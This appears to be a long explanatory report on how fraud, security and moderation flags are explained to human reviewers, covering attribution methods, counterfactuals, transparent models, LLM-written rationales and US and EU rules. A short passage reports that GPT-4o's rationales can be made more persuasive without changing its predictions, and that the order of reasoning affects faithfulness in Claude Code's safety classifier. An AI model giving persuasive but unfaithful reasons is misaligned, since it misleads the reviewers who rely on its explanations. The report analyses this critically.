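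$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here *x* is the flagged case, *x′* is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the flagged case. These shares also add up to the difference between the flagged case's score and the baseline's score.

Integrated gradients scores need not equal the Shapley values. Suppose a network scores transfers as $0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.40ab$, where *a* is 1 for a new payee and *b* is 1 for a large amount. This gives the four scores in the table at the start of this section, and integrated gradients gives the same shares as before, 0.40 and 0.30. If the last term becomes $0.40a^2b$, the four scores and the Shapley values stay the same, because squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it. But integrated gradients now gives about 0.47 to the payee and 0.23 to the amount. The difference comes entirely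 from points along the line that no real transfer could occupy, such as a half-new payee. The method therefore suits inputs that vary smoothly, such as the brightness of a pixel, better than yes-or-no facts. It also cannot explain tree models, because their scores move in jumps and so have no useful gradient.

DeepSHAP uses the layers of the network instead. It runs the network on the flagged case and on a background case that serves as a baseline, and records how far each internal value differs between the two. Then it works backwards from the score to the inputs, dividing each difference among the values that fed into it. It repeats this for each background case and averages the results. The computation grows only with the size of the network and the number of background cases, so DeepSHAP is much faster than sampling groups of inputs. But the rules for dividing the differences are approximations,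 so its error remains however long it runs, whereas KernelSHAP's shrinks as it samples more groups. Chen and colleagues say that all the fast methods for general deep networks have this kind of bias.

### Sequences of events

The methods so far explain a single row of inputs, but many fraud-detection networks score a whole history, and the reason for a flag may lie several events back. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) adapted KernelSHAP to such histories and tried it on a bank's model for detecting stolen accounts. Their program can switch off all the inputs of one event, one input (such as location) across the whole history, or one input in one event. It does this by replacing the real values with averages from the training data.

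Long histories make the number of groups even less manageable. The median history among the flagged accounts had about 139 events, so the 32,000 groups that the program sampled were a tiny fraction of the total. The program therefore goes back from the latest event until everything older has a combined share below a small threshold, then treats all the older events as one. This cut the median to 14 items, few enough for an exact calculation. Across all the histories, the spread between repeated runs fell from 1.71 times the average share to 0.98 times, which is still wide, though shares close to zero probably inflate the ratio.

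One of their examples shows how these explanations could help a reviewer. The model gave an account with 286 events a score of 0.84, but the transfer under review contributed only 0.001. The largest share, 0.48, came from a change to the account's settings four events earlier. A login and then a transfer followed that change, which is a familiar pattern in stolen accounts. An analyst who looked only at the latest transfer would have found little wrong with it. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score. The customer's age also had a notably large effect, and a later audit confirmed that the model raised more false alarms about older customers.

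### Heat maps

For a medical image, the inputs are pixels. A single pixel means nothing to a radiologist, so the software shows each input's share of the score as a colour on a heat map. Integrated gradients can score each pixel separately. LIME first divides the image into patches, then replaces a patch with the average of its surroundings to simulate its absence. Grad-CAM, another common method, uses a late layer of the network, which holds a coarse grid of the visual patterns the network has detected. It weights each pattern by how much a slight increase in it would raise the score, then stretches the grid over the image. The resulting heat map is blurry and shows roughly where the network found something, but not what it found.

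The baseline is also a problem here. Chen and colleagues note that a pixel that matches the baseline can get no credit. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, and a collapsed lung can appear as a dark area without the usual markings. Integrated gradients with an all-black baseline would give the darkest parts of that area almost no credit, even if they caused the flag.

### Measured run times

Psychoula and colleagues timed single explanations for card payments with 24 inputs, on a Linux server with an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The times are in seconds:

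| Model | SHAP, 600 background cases | SHAP, 1,000 | SHAP, 4,000 | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.78 | 6.43 | 26.38 | 4.43 |
| Neural network | 6.34 | 11.10 | 33.78 | 4.44 |
| Random forest | 22.66 | 35.67 | 221.74 | 4.55 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 119.98 | 193.31 | 241.80 | 5.19 |

A larger background makes the shares more reliable, but it raised the time for the neural network roughly in proportion. The researchers chose 600 cases as one of the best compromises. Explanations took longest for the tree models, probably because the researchers used a general method that treats every model as a black box instead of the exact shortcuts that exist for tree models. Wettenstein and colleagues' two-minute result for a large batch comes from the same collection of card payments.

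Mendes de Lima and Pisani (2026), in *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, report much shorter times on an Intel i7-8550U, a laptop processor. SHAP took 0.03 to 0.06 seconds for neural networks on three card-fraud datasets, and 0.49 to 1.72 seconds for random forests. On the dataset that Psychoula and colleagues also used, it took 0.03 seconds for the neural network, compared with their 6.34. Hardware can't explain why a laptop would be about 200 times faster. The difference probably comes from the software's settings, above all the number of background cases and sampled groups. Run times are therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives these settings.

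Mendes de Lima and Pisani found that LIME takes about two to four seconds to set up, then between 0.02 and 0.41 seconds for each explanation. The four to five seconds that Psychoula and colleagues measured for LIME may therefore be mostly set-up, which a bank would have to do only once.

Explaining all 10,890 flags in the first section's queue would take 19 hours of computing at 6.34 seconds per explanation, or less than six minutes at 0.03 seconds. Either is manageable if the computer prepares the explanations before reviewers open the cases. The gradient-boosted model with 4,000 background cases would need 731 hours, not far short of the 907 hours that people would spend on the review itself. Delay is a bigger problem if the computer starts only when a reviewer opens the case. The online retailer's analysts took only about a minute per case, so a 34-second wait would cancel any time the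 explanation was likely to save.

### From shares to the reviewer's screen

These methods output a list of numbers, one for each input, which the software has to select from and translate before an analyst can use it. In the fraud system that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe, the screen shows the score and how it ranks among other cases. Below that is a horizontal bar chart of the four inputs with the largest shares, whether they raise or lower the score. Next to the chart are reason codes, short standard phrases such as "Age value of 70 is high" that name the main causes of the score. Fixed rules generate these codes from the shares. A separate panel lets the analyst look up the raw data and see how unusual each value is.

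In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov showed security analysts a table of the three inputs with the highest DeepSHAP scores for a suspicious network connection. The table gave each input's value and score, with a plain description alongside names like `sttl` and `swin`.

Showing only four inputs makes the list quick to read but can hide what a reviewer needs. With 54 inputs, 50 are left out. Some of those may have lowered the score, and such inputs are often the best evidence that a customer is honest. In Bento and colleagues' model, inputs about account and login security tended to lower the score. If the four inputs with the largest shares all raised the score, the reviewer sees only evidence against the customer. A chart with two bars for inputs that raised the score and two for inputs that lowered it would avoid this, but it would sometimes leave out the third-largest cause of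 suspicion.

The bars are also easy to misread. For the large transfer to a new payee, the screen would show 0.40 next to "Payee is new" and 0.30 next to "Amount is high". If the payee turned out to be an old acquaintance under a new account number, the score would fall by 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.20, which is below the threshold for a flag. A reviewer might expect it to fall by only 0.40, the value on the bar. The bar understates the effect because the Shapley value splits the joint effect of the two inputs between them. That joint effect, which arises only when the payee is new and the amount is high, accounts for 0.40 of the total rise of 0.70. Software can calculate Shapley interaction values, which report joint effects separately, but 54 inputs form 1,431 pairs, so the screen would again have to leave most of them out.

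## Explaining a flag by examples, simpler models or written reasons

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. For the large transfer to a new payee in the previous section, the explanation is that the bank would not have flagged the same transfer to a known payee.

### The nearest case without a flag

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses someone with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. They treat the search for such a change as a minimisation problem. If *x* is the original case, *f* the model and *y′* the score that would have led to the other decision, the computer looks for the altered case *x′* that minimises

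$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises an altered case whose score misses the target. The second, *d*, measures how far the altered case is from the original. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. The method leaves the model unchanged and works on a neural network without anyone having to understand the network's internal values.

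There are usually several answers. Suppose a shop's model starts at 416 points, adds 0.6 for each dollar of the order, subtracts 0.3 for each day since the customer opened the account, and flags any total above 500. An order of $250 from a 20-day-old account scores 560. It would have scored 500, and not been flagged, if the order had been $150 or the account had been 220 days old. Many combinations of smaller changes would also have worked, such as a $200 order from a 120-day-old account.

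Which of these is nearest depends on how the program compares dollars with days. If a dollar and a day each count as one unit, the cheaper order is nearer, at 100 units away compared with 200 for the older account. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the input's typical spread in the data. If order values typically vary by $40 and account ages by 300 days, the older account is nearer, at 0.67 units away compared with 2.5 for the cheaper order. They also recommend adding up the changes without squaring them, because squaring favours small changes to every input over one larger change that a person can easily read.

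The choice of distance measure can change a counterfactual greatly. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, then asked what changes would have given one strong student an average prediction. The student had an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. With squared, unscaled distances, the answer included an impossible grade average of −1.6. The distance they recommended left the grade average alone and lowered the exam score to 32.4. For Black students, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which exposed a bias in the network. But an input that a counterfactual leaves unchanged may still have affected the score.

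*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that these difficulties are general. It identifies five types of counterfactual. Some are short and informative but don't exist for every case, while the others always exist but can be very numerous. Both kinds are generally hard to compute unless every input is a yes-or-no fact.

Some counterfactuals are also poor advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. An applicant told that a higher income would have been enough might change jobs to get it, which would reset their length of employment, and be turned down again. An applicant who waits for a raise might need less than the stated income, because their length of employment grows in the meantime.

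Reviewers want to know which facts to check, not how to change them. The counterfactual about account age could prompt an analyst to look for an older account under another email address. The one about the order value gives the analyst nothing to look up, and if the shop passed it on to the customer, a fraudster would learn how much to spend without being flagged. Software for reviewers should therefore show changes to facts that might be wrong or have an innocent cause, even when a smaller change would also remove the flag.

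A counterfactual states the score that the model actually gives an altered case, so it is guaranteed to match the model's behavior only for that case.

### Past cases that resemble the flag

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) presents a tool that compares a flag with past cases whose true outcome is known, which is close to what the retailer's fraud analysts wanted. The tool plots the most similar cases as dots around the flag. The closer a dot, the more similar the case, and its colour shows whether the case was fraud. If most of the nearby cases were false positives, the analyst has reason to doubt the flag.

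The main design choice is what counts as similar. The model can score two almost identical payments very differently, for instance if it has a rule about amounts over $10,000 and only one payment is just above that. Weerts and colleagues therefore tried matching cases by their SHAP values instead of their inputs. Two payments are then similar if the same inputs raised or lowered their scores by similar amounts. They also tried two mixed methods that compare the inputs but give more weight to those with large SHAP values.

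They first tested the tool on simulated analysts, whose confidence that a flag is right follows a fixed formula:

$$c = \frac{\sum_j y_j / d_j}{\sum_j 1/d_j}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance to past case *j*, and $y_j$ is 1 if that case was fraud and 0 if it wasn't. With two frauds at distances 1 and 2 and an honest payment at distance 0.5, the confidence is 1.5 ÷ 3.5, or 43%, although two of the three cases were frauds.

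This confidence mostly ranked flags better than the model's own score did on fraud data from a Dutch bank and on two of three public datasets, but it did worse on the third. Matching by SHAP values worked best on three of the four datasets. On the fraud data, the simulated analyst typically needed about 20 past cases to beat the model, so showing only the most similar case may not help much.

Four fraud analysts at Rabobank then tried the tool and rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average. Nobody measured whether they decided faster or more accurately. The simulation shows that past cases contain information that the score lacks, but a bank could use that information without a reviewer by having software re-rank the flags with the same formula. The model was a random forest, not a deep network.

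The tool depends on reliable outcomes for past cases. Weerts and colleagues point out that in money laundering the truth about many past cases is unknown, and they advise showing those cases in a separate colour. Otherwise an analyst may take a colleague's mistaken dismissal as evidence that a similar customer is honest.

Weerts and colleagues' tool looks up cases after the model has produced its score, so the cases didn't cause the flag. Other models calculate the score directly from past cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the nearest-neighbour method as the standard example. If 14 of the 20 most similar past payments were frauds, the simplest version of this method gives a score of 0.70, and those 20 payments fully explain it.

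### Scorecards and other additive models

Many transparent models calculate a separate number of points for each input and add them up. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the general form:

$$g(y) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The model starts from a constant, $\beta_0$. Each function $f_i$ turns one input into points, and each $f_{ij}$ adds points for a combination of two inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ converts between the total and a probability. A scorecard leaves out the combinations and uses a short table of points for each input. An explainable boosting machine learns the functions from many small decision trees, so the points can follow almost any curve.

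*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a scorecard that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. Someone aged 22 with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%, compared with 26.9% for a score of 0. Software chose the inputs and the points, but anyone can check the result in their head.

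Reason codes follow from a scorecard by subtraction. Barocas and colleagues quote two methods from the official commentary on US credit rules. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 130 and the applicant has 95 points:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
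|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 28 | 18 | 32 | 22 |
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 15 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 29 | 4 | 33 | 8 |

The first method gives length of employment as the main reason, and the second gives income. A fraud monitor can reverse the same subtraction to report the inputs that added the most points above the average. A transparent model therefore shows exactly how it calculated the score, but someone still has to choose what to compare the case with, as with the baseline of a Shapley value.

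Additive models can show joint effects that a feature attribution has to split between features. For the transfer in the previous section, a screen could list 0.20 for the new payee, 0.10 for the large amount and 0.40 for the combination. A reviewer who learns that the payee is an old acquaintance can cross off the first and third items and see that the score falls by 0.60.

But Koike argues that many models of this kind are called transparent but are not, because their curves have so many irregular bumps that nobody can compare them with what experts know. By default, the software Koike tested learns up to five combinations per input, so a fraud model with 54 inputs could have 270 combinations on top of its 54 single curves. An auditor would have to inspect all 324, although a reviewer sees only the points for one flag.

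Koike's own model uses only a few combinations, each shaped like a single smooth hill or valley. In one example, it predicts whether a Titanic passenger survived by adding three such combinations to a constant: −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097, or about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of this score comes from the second combination, which lowers the score of adults travelling in the cheaper classes.

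### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use a transparent model from the start instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. Part of the argument is about faithfulness, or how well an explanation matches what the model computed. A perfectly faithful explanation would be a copy of the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a reviewer can't tell whether the flag on the screen is one of them.

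Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that imitates the scores well can still use different inputs. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem, because they can assign credit to an input that the model ignores.

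Rudin also points out that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and judges who don't know this can't adjust for it properly. A fraud analyst who has just phoned the cardholder has the same problem, but a scorecard would show whether the score already includes the new fact. Complicated models also need more data entry. COMPAS uses over 130 factors, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

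Rudin argues that transparent models are not generally less accurate than black boxes when the data has meaningful, named inputs. In Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS did. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin suggests such results occur because, when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

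Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data. Koike tested explainable boosting machines on six datasets against a deep network and XGBoost, a widely used tree method. When the boosting machine could use combinations of inputs, it did at least as well as both on house prices, incomes and diabetes. The most important exception was bicycle rentals, where its typical error was 49.4 rentals, compared with 40.6 for the better of the two black boxes. Without combinations its error was 99.8, so the simplest additive models can be much less accurate when inputs interact. Koike's smoother model had an error of 66.0.

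*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities. But no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, as a monitor does, and the features of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would do best. A bank would have to try several on its own data. The study compared the methods only with each other, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by avoiding a black box.

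Rudin's argument is weaker for sequences, text and images. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models remain competitive on tables, especially small ones, but perform worse when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. The bank account in the previous section is an example, since the settings change, login and transfer were suspicious because they happened in that order. An additive model could catch this only if someone had already thought of the pattern and made it an input. Text is even harder because a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

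Rudin concedes that deep learning has greatly improved image recognition, and proposes partly transparent networks. One compares parts of a bird photograph with parts of training images, such as a particular sparrow's head or throat, and names the bird from a weighted sum of the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are built on. A person can check the sum and look at the matched parts, but the network still learns from training what counts as similar.

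### Marking the evidence

For text and event logs, software can instead mark the relevant part. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to explain why a post breaks a platform's rules. A generic explanation quotes the rule, so it is the same for every post that breaks that rule. A structured explanation tags words in the post with their role in the rule. In a post that calls immigrants parasites, the tags would mark "immigrants" as both the target and a protected characteristic, and the rest as a dehumanising comparison.

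Unlike a score, these tags are something a moderator can check against the post. For example, if the word tagged as the target is the name of a football club, the rule doesn't apply. But good tags were hard to produce. The best published model at the time scored 53% on F1, which counts both missed and wrong tags. Calabrese and colleagues therefore used tags based on human annotations when they timed professional moderators.

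The tags are the reason for the flag if the system flags a post only when its tags together satisfy a rule. If a separate classifier raised the flag, the tags are a second model's output for the same post, and the classifier may have flagged it for a different reason.

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) marks evidence in a record of computer activity. The record is a graph. Its points are programs, files and network connections, and its links are events, such as one program starting another. A detector called KAIROS predicts the type of each event from what came before and treats badly predicted events as suspicious. When KAIROS raises an alert, PROVEX takes up to 25 of the most suspicious events in each 15-minute window. It then weights the links around these events from 0 to 1 to find a small set that is enough to keep the suspicion score high.

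Dhanuka and Rastogi tested it on a recorded attack from a US defence research exercise. The record contained 118,635 events, of which 10,833 were unusual enough to be candidates for explanation. To check the weights, the researchers removed one link at a time and ran the detector again:

| Link removed | Weight | Change in suspicion score | Alert remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a command shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
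| Shell uses a file in a temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
| Shell connects to an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Remote-login service and its log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler and a temporary folder | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

Each row is in effect a counterfactual, and together the rows show that the detector used the marked links to calculate the score. The first three reductions add up to far more than 100%, so the links must have raised the score in combination. An analyst who found an innocent reason for any one of these links would know that the alert depended on that link.

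Some of the explanation methods marked different links when the researchers slightly changed the methods' starting values, so PROVEX includes a version that averages over many possible sets of links. Its reports, however, leave out how uncertain each weight is. An explanation can take tens of seconds. The software marked links for harmless but rare maintenance work because KAIROS had wrongly flagged it. The researchers tested one attack on one computer and did not run a trial with security analysts.

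### Reasons in ordinary prose

A written rationale is a language model's explanation of a flag in ordinary prose. In some systems, one model raises the flag and a language model then describes the flag's feature attribution. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) does this with GPT-4o. The prompt lists the name, value and SHAP contribution of each leading input and describes what the first model predicts. For example, given a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of 16,382.07, GPT-4o might write that the living space raises the predicted house price by about $16,400.

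A second call to the language model grades each text for accuracy, completeness and style, and a word count determines the length grade. If a text scores too low, the software can show the ordinary chart instead. The model's accuracy grades matched people's on 48 of 50 test texts. Generating and grading a text cost about 0.38 cents, so explaining the 10,890 flags in the first section's queue would cost about $42.

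Giving the language model sample texts to imitate improved its style but lowered its accuracy grade somewhat. Without samples, its accuracy grade was 100%, but the prose was long and stiff. With one handwritten sample, it wrote more concisely, but accuracy fell to 82%. Adding three machine-written samples that had already passed the grader raised accuracy to 95%. Some of the errors were grading mistakes. The grader gave every text in one set about malware an accuracy of zero, probably because the texts used words like "larger" and the grader had no information about normal file sizes. Checking a fraud summary that calls a payment "unusually large" would similarly require information about normal payment sizes.

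The samples can also introduce claims that the attribution doesn't support. One handwritten sample, explaining a prediction about a pupil, adds that "male students tend to be more likely to fail". The SHAP value for sex shows only how sex affected the model's prediction for that pupil. A language model that imitates this style could present a quirk of the monitor as a fact about the world.

These texts reflect the monitor only through the SHAP shares. The grader checks the text against the shares but never checks the shares against the monitor, so a wrong share produces a fluent but wrong reason that gets a high grade. The summaries for the money-mule system described earlier have the same weakness.

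In other systems, the language model makes the judgement itself and then states its reasons. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave GPT-4o short descriptions of people and had it predict whether each one earned above a threshold or passed a course. They asked for neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations. The prediction was the same under all three instructions in 56 of the 58 income cases and 55 of the 58 course cases. Because the model could make its explanation much more forceful without changing its prediction, a reviewer shouldn't take a forceful rationale as a sign of a strong case.

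The order of the text also matters. In the persuasive version, the instructions asked for the decision first and the explanation second. A language model produces text from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the decision can't have influenced it. The second stage of Claude Code's classifier writes its reasoning first, so that reasoning becomes part of the input for its answer. This ties the answer more closely to the reasoning, but the answer can still depend on things the model didn't write down, and testing for that requires experiments on the model.

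A reviewer can still check such a rationale against the record. If the classifier blocks a deletion and writes that the user never asked for it, the reviewer can read the user's instructions. That may settle whether the flag is right, even if nobody can confirm that the missing permission caused the flag.

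## What regulators require to be explained

A fraud analyst, the customer whose payment the analyst declines and the examiner who later inspects the bank may all want the same flag explained, but a legal duty to explain it can satisfy one of them without helping the other two. The analyst needs to find out whether the flag is right, the customer wants to know why the payment failed, and the examiner wants evidence that the model works in general.

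### Bank supervision in the United States

On 17 April 2026, three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the general guidance on models that US banks had followed since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

Its advice on explanation concerns the whole model, not single flags, and is meant for validators. They check a model, usually before its first use, for "conceptual soundness", meaning that its design, assumptions and data make sense. For models whose underlying theory may be impractical to examine, the regulators suggest "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. A bank could therefore run SHAP on a sample of past payments during validation, file the results and never show an explanation to the analysts who review flags.

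Even this is optional, since the regulators write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against a bank whose poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks that buy a monitor from a supplier may not receive its code or data, but the regulators advise them to learn how it works and check its results.

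The guidance covers deep networks that score payments, but not simple fixed rules, such as the cash-deposit rule described earlier. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore doesn't cover a language model that turns a flag's feature attribution into prose, even when it covers the monitor that raised the flag. Banks have to decide for themselves how to control such tools. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the three planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

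The same bulletin withdrew a section of the OCC's handbook for examiners that, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, required banks to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its particular use. The new guidance leaves more of that judgement to banks.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US law is stricter about explanations to people who apply for credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can request those reasons. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant,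 so a reason code such as "length of employment" can be enough.

The rule is in force, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn its advice on applying the rule to AI. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it didn't reflect the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal notice, as quoted in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), calls the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but tells the bureau not to enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

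The withdrawals did not change Regulation B, so a lender that can't name the principal reasons for a refusal still breaks the rule. But they removed an official statement that a model's complexity is no excuse, and they left lenders with less guidance on how closely a reason must match what the model computed. That guidance matters in practice because two methods in the commentary can produce different main reasons for the same refusal, as the scorecard example in the previous section showed.

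Few of the flags that fraud analysts review come under this rule. Regulation B generally doesn't count a refusal to authorise a card payment at the point of sale as an adverse action, so it gives shoppers no right to reasons when a monitor blocks their payment. It does give that right to someone who is refused a new card because a monitor flagged a possible false identity. In money laundering cases, the law can forbid an explanation to the customer. A US bank may not tell a customer that it has reported them for suspicious activity, and EU law has a similar ban. A reviewer may therefore need a detailed reason that the bank must not share with the customer.

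### The EU's AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. The duties fall mostly on the provider, which develops the system, or the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider must design the system so that its operation is transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The provider must also give deployers instructions that describe the system as a whole, including its accuracy and limits.

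Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the person who oversees the system, who may be a reviewer. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must enable that person to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it and interpret its output correctly. These requirements apply only as "appropriate and proportionate", and the Article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of something to take into account. A provider could argue that a bare score, a good manual and a table of error rates are enough. Article 14 therefore gives reviewers a claim to information that helps them interpret a flag, but not clearly to an explanation of each one.

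Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank would break this rule if it gave a reviewer a good explanation but no power to overrule the model.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the European Commission's online version of the text). The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly seriously, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, so an employer can't avoid it by having a reviewer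 confirm each flag. It does not apply where other EU law already gives the same right.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The law's preamble gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement.

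The duties do not apply to systems already on the market when they take effect, unless the design of those systems changes significantly from that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private employer could therefore install a monitor in November 2027 and use it for years without giving its reviewers what Article 14 requires, as long as the monitor's design does not change significantly.

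The status of Article 86 is less clear, but the right it grants probably has no practical effect before December 2027. The amending law postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026, when the Act's general application began according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk begin only in December 2027. The exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act apart from its bans, and every system now in use predates December 2027.

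The amending law also weakened a duty that applies whatever a system's risk level. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. The duty covers fraud analysts too, but it concerns training, not explanations of flags.

### Which flags the AI Act covers

The most important limit for flag review is in point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Annex III therefore covers a bank's model for predicting whether an applicant will repay, but not its model for detecting impostors. If the second model wrongly flags an honest applicant, the bank may refuse the loan, but the four Articles impose no duties on the model's provider or deployer towards that applicant or the reviewer.

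Content moderation is not on the list either, so the Act's high-risk duties will generally not apply to systems that flag payments or posts. Annex III does include systems that detect cheating in exams, monitor employees' behaviour or sort emergency patients by urgency. An invigilator who receives a flag about a student's eye movements will therefore have a stronger legal claim to help in interpreting it than a fraud analyst.

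### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The GDPR has no exception for fraud, but it allows such decisions in some circumstances, for example when a contract requires them. The person can then usually demand that a human intervene. Under Article 15, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

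In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

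The court added that it might be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think counterfactuals may suit the average consumer better than technical detail, and give the example of a mortgage that the lender would have approved if the applicant's debt had been 15% lower. But the court also required an account of the procedure the company actually applied, so a company would be unwise to rely on a counterfactual alone. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

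These rights depend on how much the human reviewer does. If a monitor refuses a payment automatically, Article 22 may apply, though it is doubtful whether one failed purchase affects a shopper seriously enough. Automatically closing someone's bank account would be a stronger case. If a reviewer really weighs the evidence before deciding, the decision is not solely automated, and the customer may have no right under Article 15 to an explanation of the model's logic.

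A company can't avoid the rule by having a person click "confirm". In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a team that upheld nearly every flag without checking might not count as human review. The GDPR doesn't require companies to explain flags to reviewers, but good explanations could help a company show that its staff make real decisions.

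### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires an online service in the EU to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or hides their posts or suspends their accounts. This duty has applied in full since February 2024. The statement must set out the facts the service relied on, name the law or house rule the post broke, explain why the post broke it, and disclose whether automated tools found the post or made the decision.

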